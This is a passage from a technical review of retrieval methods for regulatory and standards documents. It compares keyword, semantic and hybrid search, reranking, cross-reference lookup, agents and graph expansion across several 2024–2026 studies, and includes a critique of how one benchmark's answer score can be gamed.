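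Keyword search and search by meaning each do better on some texts. Of Singh's four texts, keyword search did better on the civil service rules on leave and on conduct, while search by meaning did better on a large compilation of rules and on India's freedom-of-information law. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) tested both methods on 23,088 questions about financial reports that mix text and tables. Keyword search put the right document in the first five results for 64.4% of questions, compared with 58.7% for search by meaning. However, a language model had rewritten the questions to include details such as the company's name and the year of the report, and such exact terms favour keyword search. Its advantage would probably be smaller, or absent, for a plant engineer who doesn't know the standard's vocabulary.

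### Merging two rankings

Hybrid search merges the two lists of results. The scores themselves are hard to add, because a BM25 score of 14 and an embedding similarity of 0.8 are on different scales. Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, introduced, avoids the problem by using only positions:

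RRF(*d*) = Σ 1 / (*k* + rank(*d*))

The sum runs over the rankers, here the two searches, and rank(*d*) is the position of passage *d* in each list. The constant *k*, unrelated to the *k* in "recall at *k*", keeps one first-place ranking from deciding the result. Cormack and colleagues set it to 60 after a pilot test and found that the exact value made little difference. The drone assistant in *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* also uses 60.

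Suppose the engineer asks, "By how much does clause 7.6 shorten the intervals?" The keyword search ranks clause 7.6 first because the question contains its number, but the search by meaning ranks it twelfth. Clause 6.3, an irrelevant clause on intervals for replacing filters, comes fourth in both lists.

| Passage | Keyword rank | Meaning rank | RRF score with *k* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 7.6 | 1 | 12 | 1/61 + 1/72 = 0.0303 |
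| Clause 6.3 | 4 | 4 | 1/64 + 1/64 = 0.0313 |

The irrelevant clause ranks above clause 7.6. RRF favors passages that the searches agree on, which usually helps, but it ignores how far ahead of every other passage 7.6 may have been in the keyword search. With *k* = 0, clause 7.6 would score 1.08 and the irrelevant clause 0.50.

Another way to merge the lists is to rescale the scores to a common range and take a weighted average:

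score = *α* × meaning score + (1 − *α*) × keyword score

A weighted average preserves how far one result outscores another, but someone has to choose the weight, *α*. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) found that RRF beat either search alone on most datasets, and that a weighted average ranked results better than RRF on all of them. On Akarsu and colleagues' financial reports, recall at 5 was also higher with equal weights (72.6%) than with RRF (69.5%).

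Even the better method makes results worse for some questions. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) tested hybrid search on seven public test collections, none of them made up of regulations. With their main embedding model, a weighted average beat search by meaning on every collection overall, but it ranked the relevant documents lower for between 8% and 21% of the questions. RRF did this more often wherever search by meaning was clearly stronger than keyword search. Yet many companies build on Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain, where RRF is the recommended or only method. A company would do well to test keyword search and search by meaning separately on its own questions before accepting the default.

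### Reranking

A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can rank a passage lower if, for instance, it explains how to test relief valves when the engineer asked how often to test them. The passage's embedding can't reflect this mismatch because the system computes it before anyone asks the question. A reranker only reorders the candidates from the earlier search, so it can't recover a passage that the search missed.

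In the test on financial reports, Akarsu and colleagues gave a commercial reranker the first 50 results of the hybrid search, and recall at 5 rose from 69.5% to 81.6%, the largest single improvement in their study. They also report that recall fell to 45.8% when the reranker received only 20 candidates. The hybrid search had already put the right document in its first ten results for 80% of the questions, so the cause can't be, as they suggest, that the document was often missing from the pool.

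Rerankers can also make retrieval worse. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment on contracts in which a general-purpose reranker lowered recall at 64 from 61.1% to 47.5%. Because a reranker scores each passage separately, it, like an embedding model, can't infer the contents of clause 5 from paragraph C.2 in the noise-test example.

Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, tested how retrieval and reranking affect answers. They asked a small model, Mistral-7B, ten questions about policy guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The reported faithfulness score was 0.347 without any passages, 0.621 with the three closest by embedding, and 0.797 with the best three of ten after reranking.

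The last figure, 0.797, appears to be a mistake. It is the average score for relevance, a different measure, in the system without reranking. The ten individual scores with reranking average 0.70. The corrected gain from reranking is about 0.08, all of it due to a single question on disease-reporting laws, which went from 0 to 0.80. Faithfulness fell on three of the other nine questions. The study also set out to compare two ways of dividing the documents but gives no separate results for them. Overall, it provides reasonable evidence that passages help a small model but almost no evidence that reranking helps.

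### Results on Abu Dhabi's financial rules

ObliQA provides much more data, with 27,869 questions on 40 rulebooks and related documents of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built it in *RIRAG* for Regulatory Information Retrieval and Answer Generation. The task is to find the passages with the relevant obligations, then write an answer that covers them all. The passages follow the documents' numbered clauses, so ObliQA doesn't test where to divide documents. Putting the 40 documents into a standard format took more than 300 hours of work.

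GPT-4 wrote the questions from the passages. The regulator's experts checked 991 of them, judged them all realistic, and marked 87% of the linked passages as relevant. But 76% of the questions need only one passage, and Gokhan and colleagues suspect that writing questions from the target passages made the question-passage pairs fairly self-contained. The list of needed passages would seldom include an exception in another clause, so a search could miss the exception without lowering its score.

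Three teams compared keyword search, search by meaning and a hybrid on these questions. All three hybrids used weighted scores rather than RRF.

| Recall at 10 | Keyword | Meaning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rayo and colleagues | 76.1% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* | 69.9% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | 67.8% | 73.2% | 77.4% |

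Hybrid search scored highest each time, two to four points above search by meaning alone. It mainly moved correct passages up the list. In the study by Deußer and colleagues, adding keywords raised recall at 10 by 6% in relative terms, but raised a measure of how high the first correct passage ranks by 15%. Higher ranking helps when only the top few passages reach the model.

But small differences in these percentages don't mean much. The first two teams both tested on the public test questions, yet their keyword baselines differ by six points, more than the gain from merging. On the competition's 446 hidden questions, the system from Chasandras and colleagues, which also used a reranker, found only 69.4% of the needed passages.

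Training the embedding model on the rulebooks appears to help more than merging. Rayo and colleagues raised recall at 10 for a small general model from 70% to 81% this way. But Deußer and colleagues found that the published training and test questions draw on the same documents, so a model could have trained on the passage that answers a test question. They split the questions again so that no document appeared in both sets.

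With the documents divided the new way, LegalBERT, a model trained on legal text but not for search, had a recall at 10 of 25.6%. Rewriting each question as a claim, hiding most of its words and training the model to restore them from the right passage raised recall to 49.5%. Training the model to place each question closer to its own passage than to others then raised it to 73.2%. Adding keyword scores, with a weight of 20%, brought it to 77.4%.

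Training tripled LegalBERT's recall, but nobody would use LegalBERT for search without such training, so E5-large-v2 is a better comparison. This off-the-shelf embedding model is about three times the size and reached 75.8% without any training on these rules. It did so without keyword scores, and Deußer and colleagues don't report how it would do with them. They also chose the length of training using the same validation questions as for the final scores, which tends to inflate those scores. The study makes a good case for training a small model when a company has to run everything on its own machines, but it doesn't show that training beats a strong general model combined with keywords.

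### An answer score that rewards copying

To score the answers on ObliQA, Gokhan and colleagues created RePASs, the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score:

RePASs = (*E* − *C* + *O* + 1) / 3

*E* measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer's sentences, and *C* measures how far they contradict them. A language model compares each sentence in the answer with every sentence in the passages and estimates the probabilities of support and contradiction. The score takes the highest probability of each for every answer sentence, then averages them separately over the answer. *O* is the share of obligations in the passages that the answer covers. The result lies between 0 and 1.

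This formula doesn't include the question, and Chasandras and colleagues, the AUEB-Archimedes team from Athens, exploited that in the competition. They used the scorer's own classifier to pick out the obligations in the retrieved passages, then submitted those sentences, joined together, as the answer. The text could be incoherent and didn't necessarily answer the question. It scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for answers by human experts and 0.583 for the organisers' GPT-4o baseline. Two other teams scored above 0.97, and the Athens team suspects that those scores also come from exploiting the measure. When the Athens team had a model rewrite each obligation as an answer to the question, its score fell to 0.562.

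Deußer and colleagues showed the same weakness by testing two models without passages. Qwen2.5 scored 0.657 without passages and 0.668 with them, and Teuken scored 0.662 and 0.673. The answers written without passages misstated obligations, left out binding conditions and cited nothing. They still scored almost as high because vague statements contradict very little, which made up for most of the obligations they missed.

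The score is also a problem for compliance work because it compares the answer only with what the search found, so a wrong answer can score higher when the search misses a relevant clause. In the relief-valve example, the wrong answer of 24 months is based on clause 7.2 without 7.6. It is faithful to 7.2 and covers the only obligation there, so an ideal scorer would give it (1 − 0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1. If a better search also finds 7.6 and the model still leaves it out, coverage drops to one half and the score to 0.83 or less.

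Teams can therefore raise their scores by discarding passages. Chasandras and colleagues raised their score from 0.471 to 0.512 by changing the filter that removes weaker passages, mainly by making it stricter. The answers may have improved, or the model may have had fewer obligations to cover. Conversely, Rayo and colleagues' retrieval was clearly better than the baseline's, but their answers scored slightly lower, at 0.57 against 0.58.

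The recall figures on ObliQA don't depend on RePASs, so this weakness doesn't affect them, but it does affect reported gains in answer quality. When Deußer and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 to work from retrieved passages, its RePASs score rose from 0.668 to 0.725. They describe this as a gain in RePASs, not as proof that the answers follow the sources more closely, and they recommend publishing a score obtained without passages next to every such result.

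Tests with a known right answer give better evidence that improved search leads to better answers. Akarsu and colleagues checked how often GPT-4.1-mini gave the correct number from the financial reports. It did so for 25.1% of questions with keyword search, 28.2% with hybrid search, and 35.0% when they supplied the right document directly. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored six or seven percentage points higher with the same retrieved documents.

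## Can a system look up cited clauses while it answers?

A passage that cites a clause usually gives its number, so if a search misses the clause, software can use the number to fetch it directly. *DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for 5G mobile network specifications. An industry partnership called 3GPP writes these specifications and publishes them in numbered releases, each thousands of pages long. A clause in one specification, TS 38.211, may define a feature but leave the conditions for using it to another, TS 38.214, so an engineer who asks when the feature applies needs both.

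### Fetching clauses by number

DeepSpecs holds 2,137 specifications from Releases 17 and 18, with one passage for each clause. A language model labels every passage with its specification number, clause number, version and date. When a question arrives, the system takes four steps:

1. It searches by meaning for the closest passages. Practitioners' questions often give little context, so a language model first drafts a hypothetical answer, and the system searches with the embedding of that draft.
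2. It uses fixed text patterns to pick out the references in those passages. From "See clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214", it extracts the specification number and the clause number.
3. It looks up the passage labelled with those two numbers. If that passage contains references, it fetches those clauses too, and so on to a set depth, which the researchers fixed at two.
4. It ranks the fetched clauses by how close they are in meaning to the original question and keeps the best few.

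Looking up a clause by number avoids the confusion between Articles 25(1) and 25(2) that Guo and colleagues found with embeddings, because the number must match exactly. In the relief-valve example, the lookup would find the test method, since clause 7.2 cites clause 4.1 of the second standard. It would not find the exception in clause 7.6, because DeepSpecs follows references only from the citing clause to the cited one.

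The noise question would be harder. Clause 8.3 of Standard A cites Standard B as a whole, so the lookup has a document number but no clause number. Even if the system reached Annex C, the final ranking could still discard the exemption in paragraph C.2 because its meaning is not close enough to the question, which is the problem the lookup was meant to avoid.

### How fast references multiply

The system can't simply keep everything it fetches. In a sample of 547 passages from ten specifications, Manvattira and colleagues found 903 references, or about 1.65 per passage. If every fetched clause contains that many, then *n* starting passages lead, after *h* hops, to

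*n* × (*r* + *r*² + … + *r*ʰ)

additional passages, where *r* is 1.65. With four starting passages, the total grows as follows.

| Hops | Passages added at this hop | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 | 65.2 |

The real totals will be lower, because many clauses cite the same definitions and the system needs only one copy of each. But each hop will still add more text than the one before as long as passages lead to more than one new clause on average. If they averaged half a reference each, four starting passages would lead to at most four others, no matter how many hops the system followed.

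In its main test, DeepSpecs started from four passages and kept three cited clauses. By this estimate, following citations to a depth of two would have given it about 17 clauses to choose from. Whether the model sees the right clause therefore depends as much on the ranking as on the lookup.

### Does the lookup find the right clauses?

Manvattira and colleagues used the 903 references to test the lookup on its own. A language model judged whether each cited clause was needed to understand the passage that cited it, and experts validated the results. The references judged helpful became the targets.

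Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the comparison system, Chat3GPP, for the same family of specifications. It uses hybrid search and a reranker but does not follow references. Each system returned five passages.

| | DeepSpecs | Chat3GPP |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of helpful references | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Precision | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Precision here is the share of returned passages that were targets. The score of 0.19 is low partly because there are only 1.65 references per passage, so even a perfect system that returned five passages would average no more than 0.33.

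The threefold advantage in recall is less impressive than it looks. The researchers extracted the target references from the text, which is also what DeepSpecs is designed to do. If the same patterns produced the list of targets, any reference they miss would be absent from both the list and the results. The targets also depend only on whether one clause helps to explain another, not on a user's question. The test therefore shows that software that extracts references finds more cited clauses than software that ignores them, as one would expect.

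DeepSpecs failed to return almost three in ten of the helpful references, although their numbers were in the text. One likely reason is that passages from the initial search took three of its five places, leaving two for cited clauses. If a passage had three helpful references, one would probably be left out.

Huang and colleagues write that Chat3GPP removes reference lists and annexes before indexing because they considered them irrelevant. It also leaves out tables and images. If it prepared Standard B this way, no search could find paragraph C.2. Some of the gap between the two systems may therefore come from differences in what they indexed.

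### Do the answers improve?

To test whole answers, Manvattira and colleagues collected 573 questions about 5G. Only 102 came from a forum where telecommunications engineers ask each other for help. The researchers wrote the other 471 from a tutorial website. Three volunteers with advanced backgrounds in mobile networks checked the questions and answers.

GPT-4o then compared each system's answers with answers GPT-4o had given without any passages. It chose the more accurate and helpful answer in each pair, with an expert's answer for reference. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Experts also judged 144 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o 92.4% of the time.

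| Share of comparisons won against plain GPT-4o | No passages | Chat3GPP | DeepSpecs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the answer | 50% by definition | 62.5% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 writes the answer | 87.2% | 93.7% | 95.4% |

DeepSpecs beat Chat3GPP with all eight models tested, by 1.7 to 5.6 percentage points. These gains are small compared with the effect of changing the model. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, when neither was given any passages, raised the win rate by 37 points.

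The 95.4% win rate also measures only how often DeepSpecs with GPT-4.1 beat plain GPT-4o, not how often its answers were right. The researchers scored some of the answers out of 5, using a marking scheme for each question that experts had checked. DeepSpecs with GPT-4.1 averaged 3.29, about two-thirds of the marks, compared with 2.67 for GPT-4.1 alone.

It isn't clear how much of DeepSpecs's gain over Chat3GPP comes from following references. Both systems gave the model ten passages. Four of DeepSpecs's passages came from the initial search, three were cited clauses, and three came from records of why the specifications had changed. The two systems also divide the documents differently and use different embedding models.

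An ablation, which tests a system with one part removed, could separate these effects by comparing DeepSpecs with and without the reference lookup, keeping everything else the same. The abstract states that ablations confirm the value of following references, but neither the main text nor the appendices report this comparison. The only test of answers with the lookup off covers changes between versions, and it has no matching run with the lookup on.

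### Tracing what changed between versions

DeepSpecs compares each version of a clause with the next and records which lines were added, removed or altered. Another database holds 997 approved change requests, the documents people use to propose amendments to a specification. Each entry pairs a change with the reason for it and the expected consequences of rejecting it. This reasoning is deliberately left out of the specifications.

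If a question names a specification, the system searches the change requests for that specification. Otherwise it finds the recorded change closest in meaning to the question and takes the specification number from that record. If a new edition of Standard B deleted paragraph C.2, the change record would show the deletion. A change request would explain it, if the publisher kept such documents.

Manvattira and colleagues tested DeepSpecs, with its reference lookup off, on 350 questions about why a specification had changed. DeepSpecs won 77.0% of its comparisons against plain GPT-4o, and Chat3GPP won 59.3%. But a language model had written the questions and answers from approved change requests. DeepSpecs could search those requests, while Chat3GPP had only the specifications, which don't explain why they changed. The result therefore mainly shows that a system does better when it has the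 document containing the answer. Even with access to the change requests, DeepSpecs averaged only 3.05 out of 5.

Compliance staff more often need to know what a particular version requires than why it changed, and filtering by version may be enough for that. *TelcoAI* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for 3GPP documents in which a language model picks out any release and specification numbers in the question. The system then discards passages from other releases or specifications.

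### Letting the model choose what to open

DeepSpecs follows every reference it can read to the same depth, whatever the question. An agent is more selective. It is a language model with tools for searching, listing a document's contents and opening a clause, and it chooses its next step after seeing each result.

*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) instructs its agent to search, read, evaluate what it has found and search again. The instructions include a warning that the snippets in search results are not the full passage. If a question links two facts, the agent should find and read about the first, then use what it learns to search for the second.

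An agent could answer the noise question like this:

1. It searches for noise tests, finds clause 8.3 of Standard A and opens it.
2. It sees the reference to Standard B and lists that document's headings.
3. It opens clause 5, which describes the test, and clause 1, which mentions Annex C.
4. It opens Annex C and finds that outdoor installations are exempt.

Here the agent can navigate by the headings, so it doesn't need the missing clause number. It can also skip references unrelated to noise. But to answer correctly, it has to open clause 1 even though clause 5 already seems to answer the question.

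Some systems described as "agentic" cannot look up cited clauses while they answer. In TelcoAI, which Ghosh and colleagues call agentic, a language model divides a complicated question into simpler ones before the search begins, but the method has no step for opening a clause that a retrieved passage cites.

### Agents compared with fixed searches

Several experiments from 2026 compare agents, or systems that search repeatedly, with a fixed search of regulatory text. None isolates the effect of opening a cited clause.

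The closest example is the agent in the nuclear study by Jeon and colleagues, which can browse the headings of the reactor's safety report, read a section or search by keyword, for up to four hops. Its accuracy was 81.5%, against 75.5% for RAPTOR, the best of the fixed methods, which searches a tree of summaries. The test had only 200 questions, so the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11).

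The agent's lead also came largely from tables. On questions that needed only a table, it scored 86% and RAPTOR 68%, but on questions that needed only text, it scored 76.2% and RAPTOR 80.0%. The agent's model receives the relevant tables and page images when it writes the answer, which probably explains much of the difference. The agent also has to browse or search for the target of a phrase such as "see Table 5.1-1", because the researchers have not yet built a tool that goes straight to it.

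An agent's accuracy depends heavily on what information it keeps as it searches. Jeon and colleagues tested a version with the same tools that chose each step using only the question and the latest results, not the evidence it had already collected. Its accuracy was 43.5%, far below that of a good fixed search.

Jeon and colleagues report that their agent takes 93 seconds and 86,000 tokens per question, compared with 1.8 seconds and 2,000 tokens for RAPTOR. The agent's figures appear to be for a version that also labels the relationships between sections. That version scored 81.0% and cost 21.5 cents per question. Without the labels, the agent scored 81.5%, took 47.5 seconds and cost 7.6 cents per question. RAPTOR costs about half a cent.

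*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated searching on a collection made up mostly of US bills about AI. After each search, a model judges whether the evidence answers the question and can search again if it doesn't. Another call to the model checks each statement in the draft answer and can request a further search if the cited passages don't support it. The limit is four rounds. The table gives the results for 356 questions.

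| Method | Recall at 15 | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 72.9% | 1.0 |
| One hybrid search | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| AI-Voyager, one round only | 73.7% | 4.2 |
| AI-Voyager, up to four rounds | 83.0% | 8.6 |

Repeated searching scores 2.5 percentage points higher than an ordinary hybrid search, with about four times as many model calls. This is a fairer comparison than the one between the last two rows, which shows a gain of nine points, because the one-round version does worse than the hybrid search. Its first round spreads the places across several documents and relies on later rounds to recover what that displaces.

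Despite the extra calls, AI-Voyager finished 95% of questions within 15.1 seconds, compared with 18.1 seconds for the hybrid search. Precision rose from 60.3% to 67.5%. Gaikwad and colleagues evaluated only the retrieved passages, so these results don't show whether the answers were more accurate.

Letting the model search for itself brought no benefit in a test on the EU AI Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) put 110 questions to GPT-5.5 under two arrangements. In one, a fixed search supplied five excerpts, and in the other, the model could search the web. The paper also repeated the test with a longer conversation in which a simulated user challenged the first answer.

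| | Five fixed excerpts | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that met every criterion | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| The same, after a challenge | 89.1% | 84.8% |
| Expected references cited, to the paragraph | 90.5% | 89.7% |
| The same, after a challenge | 90.3% | 82.3% |

The fixed search was also faster, taking about 7 seconds per answer compared with 18. However, the two setups used different sources as well as different search methods. A single, widely discussed law is also an easy case, because the model has probably seen much of it in training. A chain of purchased standards would be a harder test of the search.

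Even the specialised assistants that Virgolin and colleagues tested gave incomplete citations. One question was about the duties for AI systems that interact directly with people, and any exceptions. All 16 answers, two from each of eight systems, left out at least one expected reference. The assistant with the highest overall score cited Article 50(1) but not Article 50(4). Article 50(4) deals with deepfakes and certain published text, so the answer key may be too demanding in expecting it here.

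*Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler and colleagues, 2025), an older study, used automotive standards. It gave each document its own agent and had GPT-3.5 write safety requirements for a self-driving car. The requirements were about equally similar to the experts' versions whether GPT-3.5 used agents, ordinary retrieval or no retrieval. However, the similarity measure was too crude to show whether retrieval helped, because it did not count useful details that appeared only in the answers written with retrieval.

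### When to stop looking

Every extra step adds time and expense. On a general test of document search, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports an average of 107 seconds per query for an agent, compared with 0.67 seconds for a standard search. The agent also read about 764,000 tokens per query.

One way to limit the cost is to open a long document only when it seems worthwhile. de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, describe such a system at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity company that has to file detailed cases with its regulator. The agent starts with searches that return five passages each. It moves on to a whole document only if

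Δ*U* > *λ*ₜ × Δ*T* + *λ*꜀ × Δ*C*

Here Δ*U* is the expected gain in useful evidence, Δ*T* the added time and Δ*C* the added cost. The two *λ* values set how heavily time and cost count. The company's logs show 67 passage searches and seven readings of whole documents. In a small sample of runs, the median time was 92 seconds. De Costa and colleagues have not yet compared the system with their earlier fixed search on the same questions, so the logs do not show whether its answers are better.

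This rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate Δ*U* before it reads the document. Once it has found the noise test in clause 5, the agent may expect little from an annex at the back of Standard B, even though that annex reverses the answer. In the Ontario system, a second agent reads the long document and returns a summary or selected passages, which could also leave out a short exemption.

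Jeon and colleagues' agent stops searching when the model judges that it has enough evidence. Its answers were correct 85.5% of the time when it stopped before the four-hop limit and 78.3% of the time when it used all four hops. The researchers take this as a sign that the judgement is reliable, but acknowledge that easier questions also need fewer hops. Ju and Lee use a stricter rule that ends the search only when the set of provisions linked by citations is complete.

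Neither approach would find the exception in clause 7.6 if the agent only followed references forwards from 7.2. An agent with a keyword search could also look for the number of the clause it relies on. Searching the air-receiver standard for "7.2" would find clause 7.6, and searching Standard B for "Clause 5" would find paragraph C.2. The agent would have to run a search for every clause it relies on and limit each search to the right document, since most standards have a clause 5. Software could instead run these searches once for the whole collection, before anyone asks a question.

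## Does it help to link clauses to their references in advance?

Once software has extracted the cross-references from a whole collection, a system can use them in two main ways. It can store each passage with the text it cites, so that a search finds them together, or it can treat the clauses as a network and, when a search finds one clause, add the clauses linked to it. Both methods usually take more preparation than DeepSpecs's method of looking up cited clauses after the search, but they can find an exception that the rule itself doesn't mention, such as clause 7.6.

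### Storing a passage with the text it cites

RegulaRAG, the system behind the braking-test scenarios in *Think Inside the Chunk*, uses the first design. Before any search, the software prepares UN Regulation No. 152 in five steps:

1. It converts the PDF into text in which every paragraph number is a heading, and cuts the text into passages.
2. It uses fixed patterns to record which paragraphs each passage contains, which others it cites, and whether it includes a phrase such as "the following table".
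3. It builds a reference graph, a network of paragraphs and tables in which an arrow runs from each item to everything it cites.
4. It follows the arrows from each passage by breadth-first search. This means collecting everything one hop away, then everything two hops away, and so on, until nothing new turns up or it has collected 50 items.
5. It joins the collected text to the passage. The result, an enriched passage, is the passage with its whole reference closure.

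For instance, a passage that cites paragraph 6.6 also receives paragraph 6.3.2, because 6.6 cites it. The search compares each question with the expanded passages and picks the 30 best matches. The software then removes duplicate paragraphs, puts the rest in the regulation's order and passes them to the model.

The main advantage of this design is that the search itself can match the cited text. Clause 7.6 cites clause 7.2, so its enriched passage would contain the words "relief valve" and "test", and a search for those words could find the exception directly. In the noise example, paragraph C.2 would include the description of the noise test from clause 5.

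Long passages may lose this advantage. By default, RegulaRAG's embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, ignores everything after the first 384 tokens, and a 2,000-character passage, the length the researchers chose, can reach that limit. Unless they raised it, the text added to a long passage had little effect on the search, although the model that wrote the scenarios still received it. A short clause such as 7.6 would leave room for the text it cites.

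### Results on the braking regulation

The researchers wrote 59 correct scenarios by hand, in which a car approaches a stationary car, a moving car or a pedestrian. These scenarios do require linked text, because the regulation spreads the approach conditions, test speeds and permitted impact speeds over several paragraphs and tables. The pedestrian scenarios are the easiest because most of their details are in one section with its own table.

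GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.3 wrote scenarios. The researchers scored the results by F1, with a penalty for wrong numbers or load conditions. The table gives the average over the three models.

| Average F1 | Stationary car | Moving car | Pedestrian | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegulaRAG | 79.9 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 90.9 |
| No retrieval | 48.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 80.5 |
| Hybrid search | 76.2 | 64.4 | 95.6 | 78.7 |
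| Search by meaning alone | 28.3 | 29.6 | 93.7 | 50.6 |

RegulaRAG scored highest overall, but in the moving-car and pedestrian scenarios each model did exactly as well without the regulation's text. The prompt included a sample scenario, and the models had probably seen this public regulation in training. RegulaRAG's whole lead over no retrieval comes from the stationary-car scenarios, which the researchers had also used to choose the length and number of passages.

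On those scenarios, ordinary hybrid search came close to RegulaRAG and beat it with two of the three models. Hybrid search's overall average is low mainly because Llama scored zero on the moving-car scenarios. Scenarios of one type share most of their wording, so a single repeated mistake may have made all of them fail. The researchers ran each combination only once, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

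The paper summarises the results with a Meta-Score, which is the average F1 minus the standard deviation across the three scenario types. RegulaRAG scores 82.99, compared with 57.94 for no retrieval and 8.88 for search by meaning alone. The paper describes RegulaRAG's gain over no retrieval as a 43% improvement, but the improvement in average F1 is 13%.

RegulaRAG and search by meaning used the same embedding model and cut passages the same way, so RegulaRAG's additions clearly made a large difference, but it is less clear which addition did. The table of impact speeds spans two pages of the PDF, and converting the PDF to text broke it into pieces, which RegulaRAG puts back together in order. When the researchers inspected the retrieved text by hand, they found that a high score depended mainly on having those pieces present and in the right order. The gain may therefore come more from repairing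 a table than from following references between clauses, but the researchers did not test the two separately.

The researchers also added seven other UN regulations to the collection. RegulaRAG's F1 fell to as low as 82.35%, while HippoRAG, which has a language model extract facts and connect them in a graph, stayed between 97% and 100%. HippoRAG had scored only 62.9 on stationary cars with the same model, so this test probably used an easier type of scenario. RegulaRAG used between 14,000 and 25,000 tokens per query, while HippoRAG used nearly 500,000 with all eight regulations. Much of that went into building HippoRAG's graph, which a company could do once instead of for every question.

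### Adding a clause's neighbours

Al Masoud and colleagues tested the second design on standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. Each section is a node in their graph. Containment links join a document to its sections and a section to its subsections, while citation links join a section to whatever it cites. If a citation gives only a section number, the software looks for that section in the same document. If it gives only a document's name, the software links to the whole document.

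A section's neighbours are its parent, its subsections, the other sections under the same parent, the sections it cites and the sections that cite it. In the noise example, paragraph C.2 would link to clause 5, so a search that found clause 5 could follow that link backwards to the exemption.

A section can have dozens of neighbours, so the system scores each neighbour *n* for a question *q*:

score(*n*) = *α* × Σ sim(*s*, *q*) + *β* × sim(*n*, *q*) − *γ* × log(1 + degree(*n*))

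The sum runs over the retrieved sections *s* that are linked to *n*. sim is the similarity between a section's embedding and the question's, degree(*n*) is the number of links *n* has, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights. The first term favours neighbours of sections that match the question well, and the second favours neighbours that match the question themselves. The last term penalises sections that are linked to many others regardless of the question.

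Suppose the search finds clause 7.2 with a similarity of 0.8. Its neighbours include clause 7.6, which contains the exception, and clause 10.1, a general record-keeping rule that many clauses cite. The scores below use *α* = *β* = 1, *γ* = 0.1 and a natural logarithm.

| Neighbour | Own similarity | Number of links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 7.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.96 |
| Clause 10.1 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.89 |

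Without the penalty, the rule on records would rank first. But the penalty can also lower the rank of a clause the engineer needs. A clause that exempts outdoor equipment from 40 other clauses has at least 40 links, so the formula penalizes it too.

The researchers also tried building the links into the embeddings, which they call smoothing. It replaces each section's embedding with a weighted average of the original and the mean of its neighbours' embeddings:

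new embedding = *α* × old embedding + (1 − *α*) × mean of the neighbours' embeddings

The weight *α* is separate from the one in the neighbour score. Smoothing would move clause 7.6 closer to 7.2, and therefore to questions about relief valves. It would also move every section closer to the others under the same heading, which could make provisions such as Articles 25(1) and 25(2) even harder to tell apart.

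### Testing neighbours on 50 standards

The experiment covered about 50 standards from one ETSI series, EN 301 489, about 3,000 pages in total. The researchers randomly selected passages with several modal verbs, such as "shall", because these are likely to contain requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 questions, each based on a single passage, and quoted the words in the passage that contained the answer. The researchers kept only the questions whose quotation appeared in every index, which left more than 800.

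Al Masoud and colleagues ran eight versions of the search and counted a result as correct if it contained at least 75% of the quotation. Keeping the standards' section structure improved precision and placed the first correct passage higher in the list, but did not significantly affect recall. Merging the keyword and meaning rankings had the same benefits. Smoothing raised recall slightly. Adding neighbours and ranking them with the formula did not help. They judged the best compromise to be passages that follow the section structure, with sections of more than 300 words split further.

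The negative result for neighbours is weak evidence about cross-references. A single passage contained the answer, as with most ObliQA questions, so a cited clause was rarely needed. A neighbour could help only if the search missed the right passage but found something linked to it. Otherwise, neighbours could only take up places in the results.

The order of the steps may also have limited the benefit of smoothing. The system first narrows the collection by keyword and only then compares embeddings, so a passage such as C.2, which shares few words with the question, could drop out before its improved embedding had any effect. Adding neighbours could bring it back, but this benefit would appear only in tests with questions that depend on linked clauses. The researchers call for such tests and also think the neighbour score needs more work.

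The experiment supports preserving the section structure over adding neighbours, but only for questions that one passage can answer.

### Did other studies ask questions that need cited text?

GEMS-RAG, the system Azad and colleagues built for the US manual of road signs and signals, extends the graph to figures and tables. The graph has 18,245 links and 8,240 nodes, including 485 figures and 68 tables. Individual signs are also nodes, so when a question names the STOP sign, the system favours passages close to that sign in the graph. For text, the system starts with 30 passages and uses the links to expand the list to 40. A reranker then keeps six, and it could still discard an exception that is relevant only because of its link to another passage.

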